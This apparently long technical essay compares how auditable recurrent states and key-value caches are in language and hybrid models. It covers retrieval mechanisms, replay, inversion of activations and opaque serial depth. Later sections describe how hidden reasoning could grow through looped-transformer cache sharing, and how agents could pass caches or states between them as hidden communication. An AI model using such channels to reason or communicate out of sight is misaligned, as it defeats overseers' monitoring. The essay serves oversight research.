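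### Where the model joins a key to its value

Similar tests can trace facts that appear only in the text. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models on associative recall with 32 pairs and one query. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, while Simran Arora led *Zoology*.) They replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which made the question unanswerable. Then they restored the original activation at a single position, at the input to the second layer. The table shows the average probability of the right answer for models of width 256:

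| Model | Intact text | Wrong key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 84.7% |

The transformer and Based use induction, which takes two layers. The first copies the key to the value's position, and the second finds the position that holds the queried key. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the first layer retrieves the value on its own. Between the two layers, the transformer's residual stream contains both the key and the value at the value's position. Mamba's contains nothing useful there, and the answer appears only once the model reaches the query.

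Arora and colleagues found that, within Mamba's layer, the short convolution carries the key forward and the recurrence does the retrieving. This fits the circuit that Koren and colleagues described. In a harder task, where a key and its value need not be adjacent, Mamba without its convolution learned two-layer induction instead.

Large pretrained models divide the work differently. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied models answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which the model must answer with a letter. They found a two-step process they call gather-and-aggregate. A gather head condenses each answer option into the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head compares these summaries and passes on the right one.

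Very few heads do this. The researchers removed the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and most of the heads in the last two remaining layers. This reduced model still scored 66% on MMLU, but removing either its one gather head or its one aggregate head lowered the score to about 25%, the level of guessing. Its scores on tests of general knowledge didn't change. The complete model can partly compensate for losing either head. Given a list of 20 key-value pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. *HydraHead* (2026) reports a similar concentration in the transformer Qwen3-1.7B, where 29 of 448 heads were critical for retrieval from long texts.

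Bick and colleagues found the same two steps in Falcon-Mamba-7B and in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model converted from Llama. However, the implied attention weights were blurrier and spilled onto neighbouring tokens, and the two steps were spread over more heads. Disabling 30 retrieval heads lowered the complete Llama-3.1-8B's MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.7%, but lowered Llamba's only from 60.7% to 58.1%. An answer from a recurrent model is therefore harder to attribute to a few components.

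Bick and colleagues conclude that transformers and state-space models retrieve in the same way, while Arora and colleagues emphasise the differences. Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the other group's use of shallow models and artificial tasks. The two accounts are still similar, since both groups find one step that brings related tokens together and another that retrieves from the result. They differ mainly on whether Mamba performs both steps within one layer.

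### Removing attention from hybrid models

Hybrid models have two memories, so tracing an answer requires knowing which one it came from. The evidence very strongly suggests that exact retrieval relies on attention. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off attention in the hybrids RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval fell to 0%. Keeping 15% of the attention heads preserved retrieval almost perfectly. In Zamba2-7B, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from aggregating and left every Mamba-2 layer intact. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while the general-knowledge score stayed at about 70%.

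Larger hybrids behave the same way on simple tests. *DASC* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-Next-80B and Kimi-Linear-48B had to find an item hidden in a long text. Zeroing the stored keys and values reduced accuracy to zero, while zeroing the stored recurrent states changed it by at most one percentage point.

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) converted Llama-3.2-1B into a recurrent model and chose which of its 512 attention heads to keep. The converted model got 13.2% of key-value lookups right with no attention heads and 99.0% with the ten most important ones. With those ten heads, they could shrink the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss, which suggests that purely recurrent models use much of their state for lookups that attention heads would otherwise do.

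The position of the attention layers also matters. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* reports that in hybrids with 340 million parameters, placement determined whether a model could recall at all, although standard language-modelling tests showed no difference between placements.

### What the recurrent state still decides

An auditor of a hybrid can't ignore the recurrent state, because it can determine which words attention looks for. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs and a question about one key. They located the attention layer where retrieval first succeeds and examined the three Gated DeltaNet layers just before it.

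Switching off those three layers cut the attention layer's weight on the right pair from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers made up for it. The researchers then ran the original prompt again and, just before the last token, replaced the three layers' recurrent states with those from a prompt that asked about a different key. In 99% of cases, the model answered the other prompt's question, even though its own prompt and stored keys and values were unchanged. Replacing the states of earlier recurrent layers had no effect.

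In Qwen3.5-27B, the largest dense model tested, no single group of layers could redirect the answer. Replacing the outputs of several groups together redirected it in 98% of cases, but removing those groups left accuracy at 100%. A removal test can therefore miss a component that controls the answer whenever it is present.

These results are compatible with the finding that retrieval survives without the stored state. In such tests, researchers typically erase the memory of the context before the model reads the question, so the recurrent layers can still use the question to determine what to retrieve. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) used this design on Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. The models kept 64–98% of their retrieval accuracy with only the key-value cache from the context, but retrieved nothing with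 only the recurrent state.

Instructions showed the opposite pattern. When the context said to answer only in French, the models kept 70–80% of their usual compliance if they had only the recurrent state, and about 1% if they had only the cache. With only the cache, a model could name French as the required language while answering in English.

Erasing one memory creates an unnatural mismatch, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. The two contexts contained different values for the same key and instructions to answer in different languages. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the cache's context in the language from the state's context. An auditor who finds an instruction in the cache therefore can't assume that the model is following it, and needs to examine the state to learn why a hybrid changed its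 language or persona.

The state was also an unreliable record of individual words. After a list with words like "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly identified "sleep" as part of the list. They made the same mistake with "sunlight" when the input contained "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the cache, they correctly rejected both words.

However, some hybrids do retrieve particular facts from their state. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used two-step questions, such as where a ball is when it belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. They found that recurrent layers carry the intermediate name, "Alice", to an attention layer, which uses it to find the ball's location. They also asked whether the several recurrent layers after the last attention layer retrieve anything themselves.

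To find out, they replaced only the states of those last layers with states from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. As a control, they used states from the same story with Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen. In Nemotron-H, the swap multiplied the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 2.7 on average, and it raised them in all 200 stories. Swapping two places unrelated to the question multiplied the odds by only 1.06. Further tests, which moved the facts to different rows, showed that the layers were looking up Alice's name rather than a position in the list.

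Four of the seven hybrids did this, with the odds changing by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was usually too small to change the model's top answer, because attention had already made the correct place much more likely than the others. Nemotron-H showed no such effect when the answers were room numbers instead of places. For now, an auditor can't predict from the design which hybrids retrieve facts this way. For example, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from does not.

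## Whether a fixed state is easier or harder to audit than a key-value cache

Auditing a model's memory means finding out what happened in a particular run. Four questions cover most of what an auditor would want to know:

1. What text did the model read?
2. What does its memory still hold?
3. Which part of the input did a given answer come from?
4. Did the model carry forward reasoning that nobody could see?

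How hard these questions are to answer depends on when the audit takes place. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report based on interviews with 25 experts, distinguishes between auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating an incident afterwards. Someone monitoring a model can record each token as it arrives, while an investigator has to work with whatever the operator kept.

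The argument that a recurrent state is harder to audit than a key-value cache has three premises: layers overwrite the state, it stores everything in the same entries, and it may contain hidden reasoning.

### Overwriting and replay

A recurrent state can't be cut back to an earlier point, which complicates prompt caching. In an example from *HiState* (2026), the software can reuse the cache entries for tokens 0 to 5, but it can't recover the state after token 5 from the state after token 7.

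An investigator can't recover earlier tokens by running the update backwards. Undoing one step means subtracting what the layer wrote and dividing by the keep factor, but what the layer wrote depends on the token the investigator is trying to identify. The division also magnifies rounding errors, by a factor of about 23,000 over 1,000 steps with a keep factor of 0.99. No calculation can undo a full-strength delta-rule update, because it removes whatever the state previously returned for the key being written.

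Different texts can therefore end in the same state, as the two shuffles of five balls did. How often this happens in a full-size model is less clear. For the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2, the counting argument guarantees a shared state only for texts of more than about 43 million random tokens, far longer than anything people give the model.

Individual entries can become identical much sooner. Suppose two texts differ in one early token, which makes a state entry differ by 1, and the layer keeps 99% of its state at each step. After about 550 tokens the difference has shrunk to 1/256, which is about the smallest step bfloat16 can represent near 1, so rounding can make the two entries equal. With 32-bit entries this takes about 1,650 tokens, and entries that decay more slowly preserve the difference for longer.

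For an investigator, the practical question is whether anyone can find a way to recover the text from the state. Typical language models aren't invertible under the strict mathematical definition, so *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) counts a model as invertible if someone can find a working procedure for recovering the input. So far, attempts on states from ordinary language models, such as the decoder that Hossain and colleagues trained, have recovered the text only approximately.

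But an investigator doesn't need to invert the state if the operator kept the text, because running the same model over the same tokens should produce the same state. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) tested a form of replay that takes less computation. Its software logs the keys, values and gates that enter each recurrent layer, then reruns only the recurrence, skipping attention and the rest of the model. The rebuilt states matched those from an uninterrupted run bit for bit.

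Their measurements for Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers, give a rough idea of what each option would cost for a conversation of 100,000 tokens:

| What the operator keeps | Storage | Longest time to rebuild a state, on one A800 chip |
|---|---|---|
| The text, at 4 bytes per token | 0.4 MB | About 5 seconds |
| The text and a snapshot of the state every 528 tokens | About 9 GiB | About 0.03 seconds |
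| The keys, values and gates for every token | About 35 GiB | About 0.4 seconds |
| A snapshot after every token | About 4.7 TiB | None |

(The 5 seconds is somewhat low, because attention costs more per token as a text grows. Resuming a hybrid from a snapshot also requires its key-value cache up to that point, which the table leaves out.)

Keeping the text takes by far the least storage. *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) puts one snapshot of the state at about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B and 222 MiB for Kimi K3. The text of nearly 20 million tokens would fit into 75 MiB. *Marconi* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that, with a snapshot every 16 tokens, a single 10,000-token text took 17.4 GB in a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters, 3.3 times as much as in a transformer of the same size.

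*PrefixChain* compresses snapshots the way video formats do, storing a full snapshot occasionally and only the changes in between. This made snapshots 31 to 56 times smaller with little effect on the models' accuracy. The stored changes could also be useful to an auditor, since they isolate what the layers wrote between two points in the text. But the compression is approximate and allocates space according to how much each part of the state affects the layer's output, so it could lose details such as a faint trace of an old item.

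Replay works only if the operator has kept the model's weights and exactly what the model read, including system prompts, tool outputs and written reasoning. The final version of a conversation may not be enough, because it may lack text the model read earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that coding agents routinely edit or mask earlier tool outputs to keep the text short. Keeping only the recent text is also risky. In Wang and Wang's tests, rebuilding an approximate state from the last few hundred tokens lowered accuracy by 13–17% on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens.

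Replaying the log makes overwriting much less of a problem for an investigator who has it. But replay recovers only the numbers in the state, and the investigator still has to interpret them.

### Recovering a text from a transformer's activations

A transformer stores something for every token, so an investigator might be able to recover the text without a log. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is possible in principle and presents a method that works for short prompts.

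Their theorem says that two different prompts almost surely give different residual-stream vectors at the last token. The proof treats the difference between the two vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness), so it is either zero for all parameters or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. For any two prompts, they construct parameters for which the vectors differ, which rules out the first case. Random initialisation avoids the small set with probability one, and they show that ordinary training never moves a model into it. They also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two prompts with the same vector.

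The theorem is compatible with the counting argument because it assumes numbers with unlimited digits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, so it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A random token from the model's vocabulary carries about 17 bits, so once texts are longer than about 3,900 random tokens, some different texts must produce the same vector. A single vector in a transformer therefore has the same kind of limit as a recurrent state. The cache as a whole avoids this limit because it grows with the text.

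The recovery method, SIPIT, uses the vectors at every position in one layer, not just the last position. It starts at the first position and runs the model on candidate tokens until the result matches the stored vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. This works because each vector depends only on the current token and those before it. Recovering a 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 takes at most a million trials, whereas testing whole prompts could take about $10^{94}$.

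SIPIT recovered all 100 20-token test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. With Llama-3.1-8B at reduced precision, 10-token prompts took about nine minutes each. At that speed, a 100,000-token conversation would take around two months.

Nikolaou and colleagues mention that their method could apply to a leaked key-value cache, although they tested it on residual-stream vectors. With a standard transformer's cache, there should be a faster way to recover the text. The first layer computes each key and value from a single token's embedding and its position, so an investigator could compare the stored entries with a table covering the whole vocabulary. In a hybrid that begins with recurrent layers, the first cached entries already depend on earlier tokens, so the investigator would have to recover the tokens in order.

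Neither method works on a final recurrent state, because it has no separate record for each position to check a guess against. But the step-by-step search should also work on a recurrent model if the state is saved after every token.

The researchers argue from their theorem that if a probe fails on a transformer, the reason can't be that the information is missing. Apart from the limits of finite precision, that is reasonable for a complete set of activations, but not for a recurrent state, where a probe may fail because the layer has erased the item.

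### Mixed and missing entries

The second premise is that a state stores all its items in the same entries, so no entry belongs to any one token. An investigator who wants to know what happened to a sentence therefore has no particular place to look in the state, whereas a cache has a known position for every token.

Above the first layer, each cache entry also contains information from earlier tokens, so deleting the entries for a phone number doesn't guarantee that the number is gone from the cache. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies an extreme case, in which the last token's vector alone identifies the whole prompt. An investigator can still start at the number's position in the cache and work outwards, but a fixed state has no such starting point.

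Many caches are also incomplete. Google's Gemma3-1B has 26 layers, and in 22 of them attention covers only the latest 512 tokens (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026, *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*). Software can delete older entries from those layers' caches without affecting the model. Only the other four layers need a key and value for every token.

Deleted entries can leave traces in later ones. Each of the 22 layers can carry information forward by up to 511 tokens, so a detail could in principle still affect the output some 11,000 tokens later, long after its own entries in those layers have been deleted. If every layer had a window like this, the cache would have a fixed size and would raise much the same problems as a recurrent state. An investigator could still tell exactly which positions were missing from the cache, whereas a recurrent state has no record of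 what has faded.

Serving systems rarely keep either kind of memory for long. They delete caches to make room for new requests, usually starting with the least recently used. In a test with 128 active sessions, Wang and colleagues found that the serving system Marconi held only 86 snapshots on average, fewer than one per session. Archiving full caches would take a lot of storage. By their figures, a 100,000-token conversation with Qwen3.8-27B has a cache of about 6 GiB, roughly 15,000 times the size of its text. After an incident, an investigator will probably have neither the cache nor the state unless the operator deliberately saved one, so the text log is the most important record for both designs.

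### Opaque serial depth

The third premise concerns reasoning that never appears as text. People can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, which works best if the model can't reason at length any other way. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers prefer designs with this property, all else equal, until interpretability methods give similar insight. A recurrent state passes from token to token without anyone reading it, so it might let a model reason at length without writing the reasoning out.

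Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a design allows. They break the model's computation into elementary operations, each on at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of these operations that must happen in sequence between two steps people can read. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. In a model that reasons in ordinary text, every written token counts as a readable step.

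For a model with $L$ layers, activations of width $D$ and a text of $T$ tokens, the depth grows at most in proportion to these expressions:

$$\text{transformer: } O\big(L(\log T + \log D)\big) \qquad \text{recurrent network: } O\big((L + T)\log D\big)$$

In a transformer, each layer adds up contributions from all $T$ tokens, which takes about $\log_2 T$ sequential steps. In a recurrent network, a chain of dependent operations can move up to the next layer at most $L$ times and across to the next token at most $T$ times, and each move has a depth of around $\log D$. With 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of about a million tokens, the transformer's depth is about 64 × (20 + 12) = 2,048, and the recurrent network's is about 12.6 million. Both figures leave out constant factors, which are too small to close the gap.

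These figures aren't an argument against Mamba, because the recurrent formula is for general networks, whose steps may have to happen in order, while Mamba's updates are linear and can be combined. For example, if one step keeps 50% of the state and adds 10, and the next keeps 80% and adds 5, together they do the same as a single step that keeps 40% and adds 13. A circuit can therefore combine steps in pairs, as it can with the ball swaps, and process a million tokens in 20 rounds instead of a million steps.

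Sheffield and colleagues conclude from this argument that Mamba's depth is only moderately higher than a comparable transformer's. The software usually updates the state one token at a time, but this doesn't affect the measure, which depends on the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that could do the same computation.

The same reasoning works for DeltaNet, but the chains of operations are longer. Each of its steps is a matrix, so combining two steps means multiplying matrices. With 128-coordinate keys, that takes a chain of about eight operations, compared with two for Mamba. Over 20 rounds, that adds up to roughly 160 operations per layer for DeltaNet and 40 for Mamba. Sheffield and colleagues call Kimi K3's extra depth "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, though probably less so than if it came from stacking more layers.

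The reply seems right for the recurrent layers in current models, but it depends on the update being linear. No similar shortcut is known for the nonlinear update that makes M²RNN good at state tracking, so the recurrent formula is the natural bound there. Strengthening the update rule to improve state tracking may therefore also increase a model's capacity for hidden reasoning.

Even a low depth may not be very reassuring. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post about an OpenAI model, quotes the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, who had asked experts on circuit complexity about limits on depth. They agreed that a limit achieves little unless it is very low. Irving wrote that a limit in the hundreds (the post's author assumes he meant layers) would be a "fake bound". If he is right, the small difference in depth between transformers and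 Mamba is little evidence of whether either is safe to monitor through its text.

The numbers also depend on the counting rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put Gemma 3 1B's depth at no more than 4,490, while Sheffield and colleagues, who allow more powerful elementary operations, put it at no more than 1,954. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets most of its depth from repeatedly rescaling small tables of 16 numbers, which Sheffield and colleagues consider a flaw in their measure. Depth measures how much unseen reasoning a design allows, not whether a model did any.

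A key-value cache doesn't guarantee low depth. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a LessWrong post by MBaert, describes a problem with some looped transformers, which run the same layers several times for each token. If a model makes up to ten passes but has only five cache slots per token, the sixth pass overwrites the slot from the first. The first pass on the next token can then read the sixth pass's results from the previous token. Repeated over a long text, this creates a chain of computation that grows with every token, while the visible text could be filler. An ordinary cache doesn't allow this, because each layer reads only what the same layer stored for earlier tokens.

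A memory that outlasts a conversation raises a separate problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that depth has no limit in terms of $L$, $D$ and $T$ if a model can repeatedly read from a memory that people can't read, process what it finds and write the result back. Taylor and colleagues warn that storing memories as vectors could undermine the oversight that today's text-based memories support. An ordinary snapshot is fairly harmless in this respect if the operator has the text that produced it, because anyone can rebuild the snapshot from that text. A state that an operator carries into new conversations after deleting the text is much closer to the memory these researchers worry about.

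Agents could also use stored activations to communicate. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to disclose their models' opaque serial depth, whether shared memories are unreadable, and whether agents receive parts of one another's key-value caches. It notes that sharing cache entries could allow concerning hidden communication while adding little serial depth. Sharing a recurrent state would presumably do the same, and the state is easy to pass on because it is compact.

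### What a fixed size is worth to an auditor

A fixed-size state is easier to save for an audit than a key-value cache because it doesn't grow with the text. For Qwen3.8-27B, a snapshot of the state takes 75 MiB whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million, while the cache for a million tokens takes about 60 GiB. In a purely recurrent model, a snapshot (with the short convolution's inputs) and the weights are enough to continue the run from that point. An investigator can therefore save one file and ask the model any number of questions, starting from the same state each time.

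A fixed-size state can still be hard to read even when it is small enough to store. The Jacobian lens, for example, responds to fewer than 0.4% of the directions in a layer of the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2. The storage advantage also shrinks in hybrid models, where an auditor needs both the state and a key-value cache that grows with the text.

Another claimed advantage is that information lost from the state can no longer affect the output through it. This is true almost by definition in a purely recurrent model, if the state includes the convolution's inputs. An auditor who only wants to predict the model's behaviour therefore needs its state, but not the text that produced it.

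It is hard to prove that a fixed state no longer holds an item. A probe can fail to find the item while it is still there, and the state may keep information derived from the item after the item itself is lost. With the text log, an auditor could run a stricter test by replacing the item with another of the same length, replaying the text and comparing the final states. If the states match bit for bit, the replacement can't affect later output through the state. If they don't, the auditor can measure how much the remaining difference changes the model's answers. In a hybrid model, the auditor would have to compare the caches as well.

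The third claim, that a fixed size limits how much a model can carry forward in secret, is true, but the limit is far too high to rule out anything an auditor would worry about. The state of the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2 has room for about 671 million bits, and a hidden plan of 1,000 random tokens would need about 15,600, or 0.002% of that. Even at the much lower rate that Lindqvist and Orvieto measured for copying, 0.4 bits per entry, the plan would take up about 0.1% of the state's capacity.

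Sheffield and colleagues discuss an alternative definition of a readable step that would limit the model to outputting a small number of bits at a time. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, so written text easily meets this requirement. A recurrent state exceeds the limit by a factor of tens of millions. Its fixed size restricts how much of a long text the model can remember, but still leaves enough room for a short secret.

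### An overwritten phone number

To compare the records an auditor might have, suppose a customer-service model reads that Dana's phone number is 415-555-0142 and, about 3,000 tokens later, that it has changed to 212-555-0187. At the end, the model writes that Dana lives in San Francisco. The conversation never mentions a city, but 415 is a San Francisco area code and 212 is a New York one. The model inferred the city when it read the first number and stored it without generating any text about it.

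Suppose first that the model is purely recurrent and has fully replaced the old number. If one state entry held the old area code, 415, a full-strength delta-rule update would change it to 415 + (212 − 415) = 212, and any other old area code would give the same result. With an update strength of 0.9, the entry would be 232.3. This value retains a trace of the old number, but an old value of 313.5 and a strength of 0.8 would also produce it.

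An auditor who has only this final state can query it for Dana's number and get the new one. A good probe might also find "San Francisco". But the state could look the same if a customer had told the model where Dana lives, so the auditor can't tell whether the model read the city or inferred it.

If the model is instead a transformer with a complete cache, the entries for both numbers are still there, each at its own position. The auditor can try to recover the text from the cache token by token, which would show that nobody mentioned a city. The auditor could also test the old number's effect directly by changing its area code to 312 and rerunning the model. If the answer changes to Chicago, the old number caused the mistake.

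With the text log, the same test works on either model. For the recurrent model, the auditor can also replay the conversation and probe the state at each token to find when the city first appears.

| Question | Final state only | Complete cache only | Either one with the text log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the model read? | Mostly unknown | Both numbers, if the auditor can recover the text | Both numbers |
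| What does its memory still hold? | The new number, and the city if a probe can read it | Both numbers, and the city if a probe can read it | The same, plus any earlier state through replay |
| Where did "San Francisco" come from? | Unknown | The old number, after a test on the recovered text | The old number, after a test on the logged text |
| Did the model reason unseen? | Unknown | Yes, because the text never mentions a city | Yes, for the same reason |

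The cache helps the auditor here because it is complete. If the serving system has deleted it, the auditor has nothing to examine. If only some layers keep old entries, recovering the text may be harder. Even with every record available, the auditor can know that the model inferred the city without knowing which layers did it. Finding those layers still requires probes and interventions in both designs.

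The comparison changes if Dana asks the company to delete her old number. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that anyone who stores a transformer's hidden activations is effectively storing the user's text, and should have the same data-protection duties. By that argument, the company has to delete the old cache as well as the log. The recurrent state has already lost the number, but it still contains the city the model inferred from it.
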